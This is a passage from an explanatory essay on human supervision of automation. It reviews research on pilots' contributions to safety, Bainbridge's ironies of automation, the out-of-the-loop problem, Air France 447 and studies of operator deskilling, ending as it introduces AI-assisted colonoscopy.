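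But 157,000 does not measure how many accidents pilots prevented. The 20 percent comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group that included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots. The group used data from trained observers who sat in on normal flights and noted "threats" that the crew had to manage. The observers listed a malfunction among the threats on 20 percent of these flights. NASA's researchers applied this rate to every jet flight in the world over ten years, though malfunctions may be more or less common at airlines that the observers did not visit.

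Others also worded the claim more strongly when they repeated it. ALPA's *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), an article from an American pilots' union, calls the calculation a thought exercise but states that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times per error. An opinion article by the president of Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, credits pilots with keeping flights safe from malfunctions nearly 49 million times. The observers had recorded only that a malfunction was present and needed managing.

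Most of these malfunctions were also routine. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group wrote that pilots regularly manage malfunctions with procedures and checklists designed for them, and that cases without a suitable checklist are rare. It identified malfunctions as a factor in 15 percent of the accidents it reviewed, but they were at least as common on normal flights. Crews may have handled malfunctions so well that the malfunctions added no risk, or most of the malfunctions may have been minor. We can't tell which from this comparison, which is also rough because accident investigators and cockpit observers apply different standards.

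The ratio also compares different kinds of events. All 48.8 million flights had a malfunction, but the 310 accidents include some in which the crew misjudged an approach in an aircraft with no malfunction. The result depends heavily on how rare accidents are. If a better warning device halved the number of accidents, the ratio would double to about 314,000, even if pilots managed malfunctions as before.

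To estimate rescues from the ratio, an investigator would need to know what share of the malfunctions would have ended in an accident without the pilots' action, which nobody has measured. If the share were 1 in 1,000, pilots would have prevented about 48,800 accidents, far more than the 310 that involved human error. If it were 1 in a million, they would have prevented about 49. Prevented accidents would equal those involving human error at a share of about 1 in 157,000. Because that share is very low, it is plausible that pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to, as NASA's researchers believe.

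Barshi regards 157,000 as a conservative estimate, since pilots do much more than manage malfunctions. He proposes dividing all safe flights by all accidents, which gives 628,865 safe flights per accident. He credits people with every safe flight and blames them for every accident because people designed, built and operated the whole system. However, this ratio does not separate people's contribution from that of anything else a safe flight depends on, such as the wings.

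### Adapting on ordinary flights

Other NASA researchers asked operators what they do when a flight does not go as planned. For *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at an American airport and asked each to describe a specific unexpected event from routine operations. They also interviewed 12 experienced tower controllers, who direct aircraft on and around an airport.

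The pilots described adapting before trouble developed as well as after. Some realised in advance that a published arrival route would not work that day and prepared an alternative. Others slowed down to make room for the aircraft ahead, listened to a colleague's voice for signs of stress, or put off a decision until they had more information. After hitting a bird, one crew reported it on the shared radio frequency, which gave them extra work but warned the aircraft behind.

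In a questionnaire, 9 of the 12 controllers said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure explicitly specified. All 12 said they improvised on standard procedures at least weekly, and 8 said they did so at least once in every session at their position. Fewer, 9 of the 12, said they invented workarounds at least weekly. But the controllers had first seen a presentation on resilience, the ability of a system to keep working by adjusting to changes. Having just learned that adapting was valuable, they may have been readier to report it.

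The team checked such accounts against flight recorder data, which does not depend on memory. They trained a program on flights that were and were not too fast at 1,000 feet before landing, then used it to search for warning signs earlier in the descent. On some flights, the signs appeared and then faded after the pilot selected a lower speed or descended less steeply. These pilots seem to have prevented problems that would therefore not appear in any incident database, although the recordings cannot show what the pilots were thinking.

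Deviating from a plan is not always a useful adaptation. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 percent of flights fully followed the published route and altitudes. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, but the flight tracks alone do not show why flights deviated.

In a later survey, *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations*, Billman, Hobbs and colleagues asked two groups of Boeing 737 pilots about the descent and landing of their most recent flight. One group had 25 paid participants, and the other had 65 captains who check other pilots' work. About 21 percent of the pilots said that something had kept the flight from being a "textbook" one and that they had needed to think beyond standard procedures.

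The examples in *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II* are mostly undramatic. An aircraft was slow to leave the runway, or controllers changed the runway late. In one case, controllers told a crew already set up to land to speed up and descend faster, so the pilot had to partly retract the flaps and switch off an automatic approach mode. The paper contrasts a few celebrated "heroic saves" with these everyday actions, which often go unnoticed.

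The survey's 21 percent and the 20 percent in NASA's calculation measure different things. The survey counted flights on which pilots thought beyond procedures, usually because of traffic or a change of plan, while NASA counted flights with a malfunction, so the similar figures do not confirm each other. The survey also had only 90 pilots, and sampling error alone gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 13 to 29 percent. Only about 22 percent of the captains who received the survey answered it, and those with an interesting flight to report may have been more likely to reply.

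Billman and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. Some questions were leading, and pilots may have tried to look good or repeated ideas from their training. Discrepancies in the answers also made the researchers wonder whether two pilots had been "flying the same leg". They suggested that such surveys may work better for starting discussions than for measuring resilience. They also warned, much as Woods did, that human adaptability can let bad designs and procedures persist.

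### Which rescues people hear about

*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* explains that airlines have traditionally learned about incidents from written reports, usually by pilots. A pilot who prevents an incident has little reason to write a report. All 12 controllers in Holbrook and colleagues' study had filed incident reports, but none had focused on what went well. They said adapting to disturbances was "their job". The forms also gave them little space to describe how they adapted. NASA's reporting system had 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for the main problem, but only 4 for what a controller did about it.

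Lackman and Söderlund had the same difficulty in the process industries. Experienced staff told them many stories about people who had stopped an incident at the very start, but written records of such cases were very hard to find. Lackman and Söderlund argued that incident reports therefore underestimate operators, and recommended observing people at work. Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions*, likewise called for data on behaviour that produces safety as well as behaviour that reduces it.

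Collections of famous rescues have the opposite bias. Lackman and Söderlund selected Vandellòs and Forsmark because the operators' actions had clearly helped. Cases selected this way will show operators succeeding, however often they fail elsewhere. An estimate of the success rate would have to include both rescues, such as the landing of US Airways 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009, and failures, such as Air France 447, whose crew lost control of a flyable aircraft the same year. Failed improvisations may also be hard to find, because investigators may record them as errors or breaches of procedure.

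An invented example shows how much these effects could distort estimates of operators' success. Suppose automation meets 1,000 faults that it cannot handle. Operators correct 900 of them so early that nobody files a report. Of the remaining 100, operators rescue 40 and 60 end in accidents. The operators have succeeded in 94 percent of cases, but an investigator who studies the 100 recorded events will find a success rate of 40 percent, and an author who collects famous rescues will find 100 percent. If there had been only 200 faults and operators had corrected 100 of them early, the true success rate would have been 70 percent, but both sets of records would be the same.

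Holbrook and colleagues at NASA argue for studying successful flights as well as accidents, and illustrate this with a story about Allied aircraft in the Second World War. Planners mapped the bullet holes on returning planes and at first wanted to add armour where the holes were most common. The statistician Abraham Wald argued for armouring the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Accounts of famous rescues can mislead in a similar way, because they leave out the crews whose improvisations failed.

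### Adaptation and invention

There is fairly good evidence that, in everyday flying, pilots often adjust to circumstances the plan did not cover. Interviews, surveys and flight recordings all indicate this, and they have different weaknesses. A machine that replaced the pilot would have to make these adjustments too, and designers who study only accidents may not know about them.

However, few of these adjustments were inventions. A pilot who asks for another runway or extends the speed brakes is choosing among familiar options, often by a rule learned from experience. Late runway changes are hardly new situations either. The survey also asked only about thinking beyond standard procedures, which requires less than creative problem solving does.

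The controllers' workarounds come closer to invention, but a workaround that a controller uses every week has become a rule. The questionnaire did not separate new workarounds from old ones, and nobody checked whether they worked.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's list of rare failures without a suitable checklist includes better examples. In 2005, software on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth passed readings from a sensor already known to be faulty to the autopilot and the main flight computer, and the aircraft's manuals gave the crew no specific guidance. In 2008, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power close to the ground at Heathrow, and the crew kept the aircraft level and under control until impact. Keeping an aircraft level is a trained skill, so the crew may not have needed a new idea to cope with an unprecedented failure.

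The group did not estimate how often such cases occur. Its interviewees worried that these cases might be becoming more common, because closely connected electronic systems can fail in combinations that manufacturers find hard to test. To work out how often operators invent a response, researchers would have to count the novel situations operators face, including those they fail to recognise, and examine what the operators did in each, which none of these studies attempted.

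## Why is it hard for a supervisor to step in when something new happens?

Bainbridge made a well-known argument in 1983 that supervising makes it harder for operators to invent a response to a new situation. She began with how engineers design automated plants. They regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks that the engineers could not work out how to automate, and the engineers often give little thought to whether anyone can do them.

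### Bainbridge's argument

The argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. To devise a successful strategy for an unusual situation, an operator must know how the process behaves.
2. People build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it efficiently only if they use it often.
3. The operator also needs a picture of the present state of the process, which takes time to form.
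4. Monitoring a process that runs well neither exercises the knowledge nor keeps the picture up to date.
5. Designers nevertheless expect the operator to take over when something unusual happens.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already controlling the process from moment to moment.

The first premise comes from how people learn to run a plant without formal training. They build up beliefs about how the process may behave and use these to work out strategies. To think of the fire hose, for example, the chemical-plant operator has to know how heat leaves the vessel. If she has learned only to start the standby pump when flow is low, she has no basis for working out another response when that pump fails too.

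To support the second premise, Bainbridge asked readers to think of a subject they had passed an exam in at school and had not thought about since. She also doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because trainees would not understand or remember much of what they had never applied. This problem develops over years of supervising, but the third premise describes one that arises within minutes and would affect even an operator whose skills were intact when the emergency began.

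The picture in the third premise includes current readings and also the results of predictions and decisions, which Bainbridge had found that operators hold in mind when they expect to need them later. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Suppose the vessel in the chemical plant will reach its temperature limit 15 minutes after the flow of water starts to drop. An operator who has had to keep opening the valve by hand all evening suspects a blockage at once and has nearly the full 15 minutes to find another source of water. A supervisor who needs ten minutes to call up the trends and suspect the same thing has only five minutes left to find one.

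Taking over can also make it harder to understand what the process is doing. In studies that Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. A supervisor who is out of practice may cause the same swings, and then she can't easily tell whether the odd behavior comes from the fault or from her own misjudged correction.

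Bainbridge worded the conclusion too strongly. The operators at Forsmark had been supervising, and they took over successfully without most of their instruments, though they had 22 minutes and a manual switch that did what they needed. The premises better support a weaker conclusion, that taking over is slower and more error-prone for a supervisor than for someone already in control, and that this difference matters most when time is short and no ready-made action exists.

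### What a supervisor misses

The fourth premise depends partly on the limits of attention. Citing experiments by the psychologist Mackworth from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She inferred that people cannot do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults, and that alarms must do it for them. But somebody must then notice when the alarm system stops working, and an operator will not check it effectively after it has worked well for a long time. Plants have tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

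The half-hour limit applies to watching for rare visual signals. A control-room operator who walks about, talks to colleagues and answers frequent alarms has a different task, so we can't use the limit to predict when she will stop noticing things. Bainbridge thought that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be just as poor as supervisors at noticing changes in other variables.

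Even a supervisor who stays alert cannot repeat the computer's calculation in real time, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If engineers automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why her judgement should override the computer's result.

Some operators have responded by doing the work themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

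In early experiments, Wickens and Kessel found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017), a tribute to Bainbridge's paper, describes this work.

One reason may be that a person in control knows what commands she has given. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, expressed this advantage mathematically. Suppose an automatic controller is steering a cursor towards a moving target. At each moment it issues a command u in proportion to the gap between the target's position r and the cursor's position y:

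u = K(r − y)

K is a constant that determines how strongly the controller reacts. A supervisor who sees only the cursor has to assume that it is close to the target, so her best estimate of r is y. If she also knows the command, she can rearrange the equation:

r = y + u/K

She can now tell where the controller is heading before the cursor gets there. The second estimate is also imperfect because real controllers react with a short delay, but it reduced the typical error from 0.66 to 0.46 in a simulation with a delay of 0.14 seconds.

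Gilbert and colleagues then tested ten people. Each participant watched a cursor and three moving targets, and pressed a key to show which target the cursor was following. An experimenter, acting as the automation, steered the cursor with a joystick. In one condition, a bar linked this joystick to a second one under the participant's hand, so the participant could feel the commands. In another, the participant could only see the second joystick moving.

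| Access to the command | Time on the correct target | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Seeing the joystick move | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Feeling the joystick move | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

The differences were small, and only the difference in accuracy between feeling and seeing the joystick was statistically significant. The experimenter also steered less accurately in the two conditions with a moving joystick, which makes those conditions harder to compare with the first. The participants had to recognise what the automation was doing but never had to take over from it, so the experiment supports only one step of Bainbridge's reasoning. That step is relevant to the clogged strainer because the valve opening is the controller's command, and an operator who watches only the flow and temperature doesn't see it.

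Research on cars has not settled how much people withdraw from a task that a machine is doing. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) described earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often.

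### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person who has been monitoring a process usually takes over more slowly and less well than one who has been controlling it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and often attribute it to a loss of situation awareness. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) quotes the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three parts: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. In the chemical plant, an operator might perceive that the valve is fully open without comprehending that the controller has no capacity left or projecting that the temperature will soon rise.

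Hawley and colleagues wrote about the Patriot air defence system, whose crews had moved from operating weapons to supervising them. In both Gulf wars, Patriot units successfully engaged ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode while operators monitored. But the system also misclassified some of the objects it tracked, which led to what Hawley and colleagues called an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces. To prevent such an attack, an operator would have to recognise the misclassification in the short time before the system fired.

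In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested the link between awareness and takeover in the laboratory. Their participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored rules. The experimenters varied how much control participants had over the decisions, then made the expert system fail. With more automation, participants were less aware of the situation before the failure and slower to decide after it. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including lapses of attention and changes in feedback, but thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Participants who chose a route had to think about the information on the screen, whereas those who watched the system choose could look at it without using it.

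This supports Bainbridge's third and fourth premises, since the participants had no time to lose long-held skills. But they only had to resume a familiar task. The experiment measured how quickly they returned to ordinary decisions, not whether they could solve a problem they had not been prepared for.

A single laboratory task is also a weak basis for a general claim. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis by members of their group. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The group expected more automation to improve performance while it worked and worsen performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

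The experiments had measured very different things, such as the time needed to identify a fault and the accuracy of a decision, so the analysts ranked the designs within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by performance. They gave designs equal ranks if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the more automated design always ranked higher on performance, −1 if it always ranked lower, and 0 if there was no consistent pattern.

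| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine conditions is well supported, but the evidence of harm is thinner. Of the nine experiments on breakdowns, five found worse performance with more automation, three found little or no effect, and one found an improvement. The results for breakdowns and awareness were statistically significant in the one-sided tests the analysts used, which count only differences in the predicted direction, but neither would have been significant in ordinary two-sided tests. Tau measures how consistently the rankings agree, not how much performance dropped, so an engineer can't use it to calculate how many extra seconds a takeover would need.

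The analysts based their most practical advice on a subset of six experiments, which compared systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that also helped to choose the action. For this step, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions if takeover matters, because making a choice forces a person to use the information. The advice is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but the −0.90 is based on very little data, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

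### The dispute about real control rooms

Most participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. A student who learns a task in an afternoon has little knowledge of the system to draw on when the automation fails, whereas a licensed operator has years of experience. The effect could therefore be smaller or absent among professionals.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with failures, and did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

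An earlier talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), described other unexpected results. In a French simulator study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance in failures. The participants were mostly engineers, who worked alone and could choose not to use the system. In a 2009 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the data for signs that crews had fallen out of the loop and identified 17 probable events. After examining these closely, they concluded that performance had not dropped as expected.

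Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 study was not a proper test. They had five objections:

- The computer that helped with the procedures never failed. The crews faced a valve in the plant that would not close.
- The measure of awareness asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
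- The operators' own ratings did support the effect, since they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation.
- With only eight crews, the study could easily have missed a real difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so nobody could compare the benefit of automation with its cost.

The objection about crew numbers is serious. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between conditions. If the true difference were half that standard deviation, the researchers would detect it about one time in four. At most, therefore, the study rules out a very large effect. The result for awareness is statistically firmer, but the measure may have captured general knowledge of the plant.

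The first objection is weaker, at least for novel situations. Wickens and colleagues are right that their model concerns failures of the automation itself, but in many novel situations something else goes wrong while the automation keeps working as designed, such as when the strainer clogs and the cooling controller still works. Jamieson and Skraaning tested a situation of this kind, where a computer that still handles the procedure may well leave a crew more time to think about the plant.

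The two sides could settle much of the disagreement with a different experiment. Licensed crews would work with several degrees of automation while the experimenters recorded their routine performance. In some runs the automation would give wrong advice or stop, and in others it would work normally while the plant developed a fault. Shortly before each fault, the experimenters would freeze the simulator and ask the crews about the state of the plant, such as whether a particular valve was open. The crews would also need other duties competing for their attention, as in real control rooms.

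Such an experiment needs many crews because it depends on surprise. In the 2020 study, every scenario involved a valve that stayed open, so the crews probably expected trouble after the first one. If each crew can be properly surprised only once, the researchers need a separate group of crews for every condition. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, they would need about 64 crews in each group, or 384 licensed operators at three per crew. Detecting a difference of a full standard deviation would still take about 34 crews in total.

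A larger experiment would still not resolve all of the critics' doubts. Jamieson and Skraaning argued earlier that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot deduce from laboratory data how people will perform in them. They also had trouble applying the idea of a degree of automation to real work. When they reanalysed six realistic scenarios from 1998, counting what the automatic devices did and what the operators did by hand, they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios by changing the formula. The proposed experiment avoids this difficulty by varying one computer system in otherwise identical scenarios, but its results would apply directly only to that system.

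### Surprise

Even a supervisor with an accurate picture of a process may see something that contradicts it. She then has to work out which part of the picture was wrong before she can choose a sensible action. Fear makes this harder, because a frightened person tends to fix on the most conspicuous signal and stop looking for others. Rasmussen observed that people tend to follow a single line of reasoning when they face an unfamiliar problem. Overlooking evidence makes it even harder for them to form an alternative.

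Landman and colleagues (2017) studied how surprise affects airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots practised recovering from a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. They then had to recover from one stall they expected and one that came without warning. The same pilots had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, so lack of knowledge does not explain the difference. The study tested a trained response. Surprise would probably interfere at least as much with devising a new one, because that depends more on slow, deliberate reasoning.

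The loss of Air France 447 shows how quickly such a situation can develop. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left two co-pilots at the controls while he rested. According to the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected.

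The co-pilot who took control pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning began less than a minute after the disconnection and sounded for 54 seconds. Pilots learn to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling it up. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute of the first fault. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling fast, and none of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

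The instruments made the problem harder to understand. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the readings the stall warning depended on, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. He could easily have taken this to mean that lowering the nose was wrong.

Although the crew was overwhelmed, the initial fault was routine in the sense used here, because the designers had foreseen unreliable speed readings and a procedure specified which nose angle and engine power to set. The pilots had to recognise what had happened, but they did not have to invent a response. The BEA concluded that the startle effect played a major role in destabilising the flight path. It also noted that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude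 with unreliable speed readings. A single accident cannot show how much each of these contributed, or whether the pilots would have coped better if they had been flying by hand all night. Crews of similar aircraft had lost their speed readings before and recovered, so the sudden return of control is not enough on its own to cause a disaster.

### When automation gives people time to think

On Air France 447, the autopilot stopped working when the crew most needed time. An autopilot that keeps working may instead give the crew more time. In a study published in 1983, the same year as Bainbridge's paper, Johannsen and Rouse examined how deeply pilots planned ahead in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. In abnormal situations, pilots planned less deeply when they used the autopilot, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. In emergencies, they planned more deeply with it, apparently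 because flying took less of their attention.

This finding limits Bainbridge's argument without refuting it. Controlling a process by hand keeps a person's picture of it up to date, but it also uses attention she needs to work out something new. In a mild abnormality, a pilot with an autopilot may leave matters to it. In an emergency, she has a strong reason to think, and the autopilot frees her attention to do so. The crew of United 232 had no autopilot that could control the damaged aircraft, so one person had to work the throttles continuously to let the others attend to anything else.

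The same reasoning may help explain why Jamieson and Skraaning's crews did not suffer from more automation, since their computer kept helping after the valve failed. It also suggests that designers should ask which parts of an automated system will still work in an emergency, as well as how much of the task it does on an ordinary day. In the chemical plant, a controller that could use a reserve tank to hold the vessel at a safe temperature for an extra half hour would give the operator time to find the blocked strainer, even if she had been paying little attention beforehand.

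Automation frees attention only if the operator is willing to leave part of the work to it. Bainbridge cited an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The participants still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer's decisions only added to their work.

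## Do operators lose the skills that new problems demand?

Even a fully attentive operator may lack the skills to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that people keep their knowledge of a process only by using it, and that they rarely use it when a computer runs the process. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it.

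### Fading, never learning and not using

Suppose a computer in the chemical plant calculates how much heat the cooling water removes from the reactor vessel. An operator who did this calculation by hand for ten years may make mistakes in it after five years of reading the answer from a screen, because her skill has faded. A colleague who joined after the computer arrived may never have learned the calculation. The night-shift operator may still be able to do it but not bother, because the screen has always been right.

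All of them will miss a wrong figure on the screen, so an investigator can't tell from their errors what each has lost. If she asks them to do the calculation, the night-shift operator will succeed. To distinguish the other two, she needs to know how well each could do it before the computer took over. A skill that an operator has but doesn't use is not lost, but it is no more help in an emergency than a lost one.

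### Airline pilots without their computers

Some skills fade faster than others. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

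Airline pilots fly often, but computers do much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, with about three quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which navigates along a stored route.

To test manual flying, the researchers had pilots follow a route with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (which shows what control movements to make), and by hand without one. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went well off course. While approaching the airport area by hand without the flight director, the pilots made 1 course error, 7 speed errors and 5 altitude errors, out of 48 assignments of each kind.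 With the autopilot on, they made 0, 4 and 1. The differences were not statistically significant, but a moderate effect could go undetected in a sample this small.

The pilots did worse when they had to break off a landing and climb away. Out of 32 speed assignments, they missed 2 with the flight director and 12 without it. These figures come from the results table, but the accompanying text reverses the two conditions. Overall, manual control had held up well, considering that only 2 of the 16 pilots said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

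The researchers then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons on the ground, as they had learned early in their training. None of the pilots had kept up this skill.

| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio to a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Holding the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Reaching the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
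| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the flight without any of these errors. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what they had to do next. Four read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it.

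Finally, the researchers introduced three instrument faults. They had secretly disabled the system that normally warns of such faults, and they had told the pilots that the copilot, who was working with the researchers, would not offer advice.

| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
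| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Noticing a fault was therefore much easier than dealing with it. In the airspeed failure, eight pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, including one who set it off 13 times. The seven pilots whose airline training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

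### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5 percent of the time when it was not. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and got more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76), but Casner and colleagues found no such link with errors in hand control.

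With only 16 pilots, these correlations are imprecise. An approximate 95 percent interval for the first is 0.09 to 0.83. The researchers also can't tell what causes what. Pilots who stop following the computer's work may lose the ability to do it themselves, as Casner and colleagues suggested. Or some pilots may be more easily distracted, and would have made more errors even if they had navigated by beacon throughout their careers. A companion study of mind-wandering doesn't settle this, because it used the same simulator sessions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

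The experiment also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. It shows that they were weak at these tasks, but not how much they had lost. Later writers have sometimes overlooked this. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, used a formula in which skill declines exponentially without practice:

R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt)

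R(t) is the level of skill after time t, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov credited Casner and colleagues with finding that mental skills declined by about 30 percent over four months. At that rate, a pilot would fall to 80 percent of her original level in about two and a half months. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot in a single day, so they had no data to calculate a rate of forgetting from.

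### Why weak diagnosis harms invention more than weak hand control

Hand control is mostly what Rasmussen calls skill-based behaviour, and an operator uses it to carry out an action she has already chosen. Tracking the state of a system and diagnosing a fault come before that choice. The chemical-plant operator could be clumsy with a hand valve and still work out that the strainer is blocked, think of the fire hose and ask a colleague to connect it. If she can work the valve well but can't explain why the flow is dropping, she has no reason to think of the hose.

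Manual skill still matters when a solution is delicate to carry out. The crew of United 232 had to think of steering with the throttles and then do it. A pilot who finds hand flying difficult will also have less attention left for working out what is wrong. But nearly all new solutions depend on some understanding of the problem, while many need no fine control.

Casner and colleagues did not test whether pilots could invent solutions. Navigating by beacon is a routine skill. The instrument faults were closer to an unfamiliar problem, because the pilots had to reason from conflicting readings without the usual warning, but designers had foreseen such faults and remedies already existed.

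### A nine-week experiment

To show that automation causes a skill to fade, researchers need to decide who uses the automation and test the same people before and after. Katherine Volz did this at Iowa State University in *Cognitive skill degradation* (2018). Volz first interviewed pilots about flight planning. They considered calculation and estimation especially hard for novices, and Volz concluded that these skills were vulnerable to disuse. Pilots use rough estimates to check a computer's answer, for example to notice that a fuel figure is far too low because someone mistyped the distance.

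She then taught students with no experience of flight planning to use an E6-B, a hand-operated calculator for working out headings, times and fuel. Of the 59 who began, 46 completed all five sessions over nine weeks. One group used the E6-B every time, and another alternated between it and a tablet program. A third, the automation group, used the E6-B in the first and last sessions and the tablet in the three between. Volz and her supervisor, Michael Dorneich, published the work in 2020 as *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*.

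| Group | Correct in first session | Correct in last session | Time taken in last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| E6-B every time | 73% | 50% | 6.8 minutes |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% | 8.9 minutes |
| Tablet in the middle sessions | 78% | 37% | 10.1 minutes |

The automation group's scores dropped significantly more than those of the group that always worked by hand. The automation group also took longer in the last session and found the work more demanding. Volz concluded that using the tablet had not preserved the skill.

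The effect on accuracy is less certain than this suggests. The groups' final scores did not differ significantly, and the automation group's drop was larger partly because that group started five points higher. The students who always worked by hand also got much worse, almost entirely between the first and second sessions. Volz deliberately gave them no feedback, so they may have been repeating mistakes without knowing it.

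The experiment supports the idea that a recently learned skill can fade when a machine does the work, but we can't infer from it how quickly an experienced pilot would lose the same skill. The skill it measured was also routine, since each session repeated the same kinds of question with new numbers. Volz did not test whether students who had used the tablet were worse at noticing an implausible answer, which would have been more relevant to new problems.

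### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined what happened when doctors who regularly used such a system worked without it.

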